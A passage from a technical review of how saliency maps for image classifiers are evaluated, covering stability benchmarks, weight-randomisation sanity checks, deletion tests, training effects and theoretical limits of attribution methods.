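Some of these results may reflect errors in the software. On seven of the medical datasets with ViT-Base, the combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a sensitivity of exactly 0.000, with a standard deviation of 0.00. A map that depends on random noise should change at least slightly when the image does. Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records the drop in confidence, also scored exactly zero on ResNet-50 with the ImageNet photographs. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to occlusion's lack of randomness, but the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients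 and Grad-CAM aren't random either, and all scored well above zero. Two of the benchmark's other scores, one based on confidence and one on accuracy, are identical for every method, which is also suspicious.

The benchmark's broader finding is that steadiness and faithfulness don't go together. Kowsar and colleagues estimated faithfulness partly with the deletion score that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE (lower is better) and its opposite, insertion (higher is better). Insertion measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers as the software reveals pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

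| Network | Test | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.630 | 0.320 | 0.564 |
| | Deletion | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| ViT-Base | Insertion | 0.525 | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| | Deletion | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| CLIP | Insertion | 0.384 | 0.298 | 0.360 |
| | Deletion | 0.248 | 0.068 | 0.067 |

On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad was among the best methods at insertion even though its maps were the least steady. Grad-CAM came first at insertion and last at deletion, so its faithfulness ranking depends on which test is used. Its coarse maps reveal large connected pieces, which help a network recognise the object. Removing the scattered pixels highlighted by a noisy gradient map may disrupt a network's prediction faster than removing one large piece, whether or not those pixels mattered in the original picture.

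### Visible edits that keep the predicted class

Another recent benchmark, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, uses edits that people can see. It rotates photographs by 15 degrees, shifts them by 20 pixels, makes them 1.5 times brighter, adds noise or compresses them as JPEGs. Each edit has a single fixed strength. The benchmark covers Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), but not SmoothGrad, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

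They compare two maps only if the network predicts the same class before and after the edit. If the prediction changes, they argue, the explanation should too. This condition is loose, because the confidence could fall from 95% to 40% without changing the predicted class.

Their overall score is the average of the similarity (SSIM) between the maps, the rank correlation between the maps' values, and the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map. They rescale the rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship, and they calculate the overlap by dividing the number of values in both top-100 groups by the number in at least one group. The table gives the averages for ImageNet, with the rank correlations converted back to the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship.

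| Method | Similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 100 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM had the highest overall score on every network and dataset, and the overall scores understate how much it differed from integrated gradients. The ranking of pixels hardly changed in the Grad-CAM maps but changed greatly in the integrated gradients maps. The two integrated gradients maps had an overlap of 0.060, which means they shared roughly 11 of their top 100 values, compared with about 48 for Grad-CAM.

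The small number of usable images is a serious problem. On average across the networks and datasets, only 0.1% of images kept their predicted class after the shift, 0.8% after the brightness change and 1.0% after compression, compared with 34.5% after noise and 30.9% after rotation. It is surprising that a 20-pixel shift would change nearly every prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black border it leaves may be responsible.

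The figures also contradict each other. The reported average for ImageNet across all networks and edits is 63.3%, but averaging the highest reported rate for each of the five edits gives only about 41%. Either some numbers are wrong or the averages leave out some edits. In any case, the results mostly describe noise and rotation.

The rotation test also favours blurry maps, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar don't rotate the maps back before comparing them. A broad Grad-CAM highlight still overlaps with its old position after a 15-degree rotation, but the thin lines of an integrated gradients map mostly don't. But integrated gradients also did badly when Tětková and Hansen rotated the maps back, so the missing correction doesn't fully explain its low score here.

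Grad-CAM's lead on the vision transformer needs separate caution. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied Grad-CAM to the last block of ViT-B/16. If the software used that block's output, the image patches had no gradient, so the map could be very steady but contain little information about which patches mattered.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse 7 × 7 grid absorbs small changes before they affect the ranking. The low overlap of the top 100 values fits this explanation, since the brightest point can jump from one cell to the next while the rest of the map stays almost the same. Averaging the integrated gradients scores over the same grid before comparing the maps would show how much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the coarse grid.

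## Whether steady maps show what the model does

A high score for semantic continuity doesn't show that a saliency map is faithful to the model, because maps made without any model can also follow a gradual edit in the right order. Researchers need other tests to tell faithful maps from these. Some tests change the model instead of the image, and others delete the parts of the image that the map highlights.

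### A map that copies the picture

Suppose a bright shape fades into a black background, and a "saliency map" simply copies the picture, so that each pixel's score is its brightness. Let m be this map at full contrast and c the contrast, which falls from 1 to 0. At contrast c the map is cm, and its mean squared deviation from the reference map is

$$D(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (m_i - c\,m_i)^2 = (1 - c)^2 \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i^2$$

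The last sum does not depend on c, so the distance grows at every step, and its Spearman correlation with the strength of the fade is exactly 1, the same as Grad-CAM's in Huang and colleagues' contrast test. The copy's Pearson correlation is about 0.97, higher than Grad-CAM's 0.879 and RISE's 0.941. An edge map does equally well, because halving the contrast halves the strength of every edge.

Grad-CAM could get a perfect score on a fading-contrast test even if the network has learned nothing. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by c multiplies every activation by c, whatever the network's weights are. If the Grad-CAM weights are fixed, as in ResNet-18, the whole map shrinks by the same factor, and its squared distance from the original map is proportional to (1 − c)². Unless the map is blank, its rank correlation with the original is 1, whether the network is trained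 or random. Most trained networks have biases, so this is not exact for them, but fading contrast is still a weak test of whether a map reflects what a network has learned.

Rescaling each map so that its highest score is 1 would remove the copy's advantage. The rescaled copies are identical at every contrast above zero, so the distance stays at zero until the shape disappears. In a series of 100 images, Kendall's correlation, adjusted for ties, would drop from 1 to 0.14. But rescaling would do the same to a Grad-CAM map that faded evenly because the model's response was fading, so it cannot distinguish that map from the copy.

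### When confidence rises with the edit

Huang and colleagues' second definition, which ties map distance to the model's confidence, is harder to satisfy with a map that doesn't use the model. For the classifier whose confidence over four edits was 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, an edge map moves further from the reference at every step, so its distance has a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the confidence. The correlation would be 1 for a map whose distance rises and falls with the confidence.

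This protection disappears if the confidence rises by any amount at every step, because the edge map then has a perfect rank correlation again. For example, a classifier's confidence might barely fall until a shape has faded to 10% contrast, and then fall steeply. The copied picture starts changing long before the classifier does, yet its rank correlation with the change in confidence is still 1. Pearson's correlation would be about 0.58, which shows the mismatch better.

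Even Pearson's correlation can be high for a map that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the confidence stays flat for the first twelve of twenty edits and then rises evenly. If an edge map's distance grows with the square of the number of edits, its Pearson correlation with the confidence would be about 0.94. Grad-CAM scored 0.994 on the face where the classifier correctly detected the glasses, which is better but much closer to 0.94 than to zero. Scoring an edge map on the same faces would show how much of each explainer's result comes from the picture alone.

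Edits that change the picture but not the model's output, such as the specially adjusted dogs in Yang and Kim's benchmark, would show most clearly whether a map reflects the model or just the picture. The opposite approach is to keep the picture and change the model.

### Resetting the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until no learned weights remain. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network to memorise the wrong answers. That network reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but could only guess on new ones. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

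The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers reset, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the test with shuffled labels.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after they reset several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the layers nearest the output.

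Multiplying by the difference from the baseline explains both results. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero for every network, and bright pixels tend to get large scores of either sign. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are not black and two networks have completely unrelated gradients. If q is the share of pixels that are not black, the rank correlation between the absolute scores is

$$\rho = \frac{1 - q}{1 - q + q^2/3} \approx 0.98 \quad \text{for } q = 0.2$$

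Maps of absolute scores from two networks with nothing in common can be almost perfectly correlated only because both maps contain the outline of the same object. When the scores keep their signs, the correlation is zero. In an edit series where a bright object fades in on a black background, the object would gradually light up in a map of absolute scores even if the network's weights were random.

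Grad-CAM's passing result also depended on the similarity measure. When measured by SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Part of the reason may be that SSIM gives broad, blurry maps high similarity scores even when their highlights differ.

Researchers have since disputed what these tests prove. A map of random noise would pass if the software drew new noise each time, because it would not resemble the original map. Passing therefore doesn't show that a map is faithful. Failing is also hard to interpret, because a network with random weights still responds to edges, so some similarity between its maps and those of a trained network may be correct.

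### Maps that stay the same when they should not

A version of the weight test on chest X-rays gave different results. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on networks that detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung. One of the methods was XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels. They also trained the same type of network twice and measured how similar the two networks' maps were, which they call repeatability.

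A method passed the weight test if its maps from before and after the network's weights were randomised had a lower SSIM than its maps of two different X-rays normally do. It passed the repeatability test if its maps from the two trained networks had an SSIM above 0.5.

| Method | Weight test, collapsed lung | Weight test, pneumonia | Repeatable, collapsed lung | Repeatable, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
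| Vanilla gradient | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

XRAI had the most repeatable maps on both tasks, with an SSIM of 0.643 for collapsed lungs and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad had the least repeatable, at 0.176 and 0.270. But XRAI failed the weight test on both tasks, so some of the similarity between its maps from different trained networks may come from the X-ray itself, which is the same for every network.

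However, low repeatability is not necessarily a fault, because two networks with similar accuracy may rely on different parts of an X-ray, and faithful maps would then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps need not agree but consider some agreement desirable.

Two results differed from those in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments: guided backpropagation passed this time, and the vanilla gradient failed on collapsed lungs. The vanilla gradient is the derivative of the network's output, so it depends on the weights even though it failed. The threshold for passing may partly explain the failure. A noisy method's maps of two different X-rays have little in common, so its threshold is very low, and randomising the weights may not push the similarity below it. A method with broad, similar-looking maps has a higher threshold, which is easier to fall below.

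Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps located the disease. For pneumonia, the average of all the boxes marking the disease in the training and validation images located it better than every method except XRAI, although this average does not depend on the network or the patient. SmoothGrad's maps located pneumonia better when they came from a network with random weights than from the trained one.

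### Deleting what the map highlights

Deletion tests check faithfulness more directly. Kuturin and colleagues ran one on their AI-image detector by blurring parts of each image, starting with those with the highest scores on a map, and measuring how far the detector's output fell. They then subtracted the fall for a random map. The table gives the average advantage over the random map, with 95% intervals, for 200 photographs with local AI edits and 60 entirely AI-generated images.

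| Map | Edited photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 (0.093 to 0.176) | 0.069 (0.045 to 0.096) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | 0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
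| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |
| Blob at the image centre | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge map | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad clearly beat the random map on both sets of images. None of the three Grad-CAM variants clearly beat it on either set, and Grad-CAM itself did worse than random on the generated images. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one in the continuity benchmarks, where Grad-CAM usually came first and integrated gradients often did badly.

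The reversal may not apply to ordinary convolutional networks. The detector uses a vision transformer, on which Grad-CAM can produce unstable or blank maps, and Grad-CAM returned a blank map for 7 of the 200 edited photographs. The test may also have favoured integrated gradients, because it blurred the image and Kuturin and colleagues had used a blurred copy of the image as the method's baseline. The method's scores therefore described the effect of moving from a blurred image to a sharp one.

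In the noise test that scrambled the integrated gradients and Grad-CAM maps, the three model-blind controls scored a perfect 0.00. Kuturin and colleagues write that the zero "is no virtue", because a constant map is trivially stable. But attention rollout was both steady and successful in the deletion test, where it beat the random map on both sets of images.

The results depended on the detector as much as on the saliency method. An earlier version of the detector classed 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on those photographs no map did better than the random one. When Kuturin and colleagues switched to a better detector, twelve of the seventeen maps they compared with the random map beat it on edited photographs. If a detector misses an edit, its output may barely respond to the edit, which leaves little for a map to explain, so even a faithful method may do no better than the random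 map.

The maps' overlap with the edited region predicted their deletion scores poorly. The centre blob scored 0.462 for overlap (average precision), compared with 0.180 for integrated gradients and 0.170 for the random map, mainly because people tend to edit things near the middle of a photograph. Someone checking the maps by eye would probably have preferred the blob.

The edited regions also did not always match the pixels that changed. For each photograph, Kuturin and colleagues compared the changed pixels with the region that the AI tool had been asked to edit. The median share of the changed area outside this region was 34.5% for images from a GPT model, 1.14% for Flux and 0.19% for Bria. The tasks also differed, since the GPT model inserted objects into scenes while the other two filled in a marked area. For 37 of the 368 photographs, more of the change lay outside the region than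 inside it.

The same problem could affect an experiment with glasses. In Huang and colleagues' series where Grad-CAM highlighted the left cheek, comparing the images pixel by pixel would help show whether the generative model had changed anything there.

### Deletion tests have their own problems

Deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Kuturin and colleagues, using the earlier detector, replaced them with an average colour instead of blurring them. One of their own methods then scored better than random instead of worse, though neither difference from random was statistically significant.

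Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found similar problems in a more systematic test. They applied four saliency methods and an edge detector to a network that classifies small photographs, and ran deletion tests on 10,000 images. Sensitivity analysis beat deep Taylor decomposition when they replaced pixels with random colours, but the two methods were indistinguishable when they used the average colour instead.

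They also reversed the order of deletion, removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. If a map is faithful, this should hardly affect the output. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition did best in this version, although they had done badly when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little that the network needs. A map that ignores the model can therefore do well even on a test of faithfulness.

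The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank the same way on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value in any version of the test was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average deletion score is therefore weak evidence of whether its map of a particular photograph is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and did not include Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, so the problem may be milder or worse for other networks and methods.

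### Whose property is steadiness?

A steady map could be due to the explainer or to the model. Elangovan and Ting argue that stability is a property of the model and explainer together, and that a claim about one network's stable explanations makes sense only if it names the explainer. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and computed maps before and after fine-tuning the networks' deeper layers. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

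The study compared maps of the same X-rays at two stages of training, so its results do not show how the maps respond to edits to the images. Its main measure was the overlap between the regions highlighted at the two stages, where 1 means identical regions. It also reported the correlation between the two maps' scores.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
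|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 had the largest overlap with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 had the largest with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks swapped places, and ResNet50V2 came last both times, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal.

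Measured by correlation, ResNet50V2 had the most stable maps with both explainers. The two measures can disagree because highlighted regions can shrink or grow a lot while the pattern inside them stays similar. Stability seems to depend on the measure as well as on the network and the explainer.

A change in the map between the two stages may also accurately reflect a change in the network. Fine-tuning changed the networks' weights and improved their performance, so they may have started to use different parts of the X-rays. Elangovan and Ting's choice of images rules out changes from wrong to right answers, but a network can reach the same right answer in a different way.

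### Training can make maps steadier

Researchers can change how steady a saliency map is without changing the saliency method. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) did so in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* by changing only the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights. They argue that higher learning rates favour networks whose gradients vary less between nearby images.

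For each image, the sensitivity test searched for a small change that altered the direction of the gradient map as much as possible while leaving the output nearly the same. The score is near 0 if the map stays the same and can reach about 2. A well-chosen learning rate made ResNet-50's maps steadier, lowering the average score from 0.61 to 0.10, while accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.

Another of their comparisons had the opposite result. They trained a ResNet-50 normally and then replaced its ReLUs with a smoother function. The sensitivity fell to 0.00, the best score in the table, but the network's accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The maps may have described this broken network correctly, but their steadiness did not show that it was broken.

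The benefit of a larger learning rate also depended on the explainer. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a larger rate often did not make maps from a transformer's attention weights steadier, and could make them less steady.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, can make saliency maps steadier by one measure and less steady by another. Maps from the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients changed less when the researchers added noise to an image. But relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output, got worse. For the vanilla gradient on small pictures of clothing, this score rose from 11.03 to 13.12, where lower is better.

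The two results are compatible. Adversarial training also makes the output steadier, so if the change in the map halves while the change in the output falls to a quarter, the ratio of map change to output change doubles. This ratio is closer to semantic continuity because it depends on how the model responds.

The researchers then added a layer that blurs the network's feature maps during adversarial training. This lowered the score for clothing to 11.77, but the score for small photographs barely changed, from 2.55 to 2.54, still above the 2.33 for ordinary training. For integrated gradients on the same photographs, the researchers report the score with blurring as 4.36 in one place and 4.16 in another. Only the second would be an improvement on the 4.25 for ordinary training.

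Steadier maps were not always more faithful. For integrated gradients on the clothing pictures, the blurring layer improved output stability but lowered the deletion score from 0.31 to 0.28, where higher is better. The layer improved both measures for the vanilla gradient.

In the same study, 65 graduate students saw the gradient maps and rated their trust in the networks' classifications from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training and 3.14 for adversarial training with blurring, yet the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on both sets of images. The students' preference had some basis, because the adversarially trained networks were much harder to mislead, but they could hardly have known that from the maps and probably trusted the ones that looked cleaner.

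### What one map cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear explainers, such as integrated gradients, have limits that careful design and testing cannot remove. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its map is the sum of their maps.

A model with one pixel shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

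Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so any complete method must give the pixel a score of 1 in both. But slightly darkening the pixel lowers the first model's output and raises that of the second, whose slope at 1 is −1. A reader cannot tell from the score which will happen. The vanilla gradient gives the correct direction for each model, with scores of 1 and −1, but it does not give the total change from the baseline.

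A gradual edit distinguishes the two models. When the pixel darkens from 1 to 0.9, its integrated gradients score falls to 0.9 in the first model and rises to 1.08 in the second. But these scores equal the models' outputs for the edited pixel, so comparing the outputs would reveal the same difference without a saliency map. With many pixels, the map also shows how the total score is divided among them.

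One reply to such results is that they concern what a map can guarantee across a wide range of possible models, and a trained network might behave much better than the second model above. That is a reasonable hope, but someone would have to test it on the network. To find out whether the glasses affect the answer, for example, removing them from the image and running the model again is more direct than interpreting any map.

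Fokkema and colleagues proved that making explanations robust can conflict with making them show people how to change an outcome. The ball on a grey background, with an output of |x|, shows why. If the ball is slightly brighter than the background, brightening it is the best way to raise the output, so a helpful score is positive. If the ball is slightly darker, darkening it is best, so a helpful score is negative. A score that changes continuously from positive to negative must pass through zero, where it doesn't indicate which way to change the ball's brightness. The signed SmoothGrad map passes through zero in this way, while the vanilla gradient has the helpful sign on both sides but jumps between them.

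This conflict arises partly from asking for a single map. When the ball exactly matches the background, brightening and darkening it work equally well, so an explanation that listed both would be correct and helpful. An explainer could also warn users when an image is close to such a switch. Either way, a jump in a saliency map would not necessarily be an error, and someone would have to check whether the model's behaviour switched at the same point.
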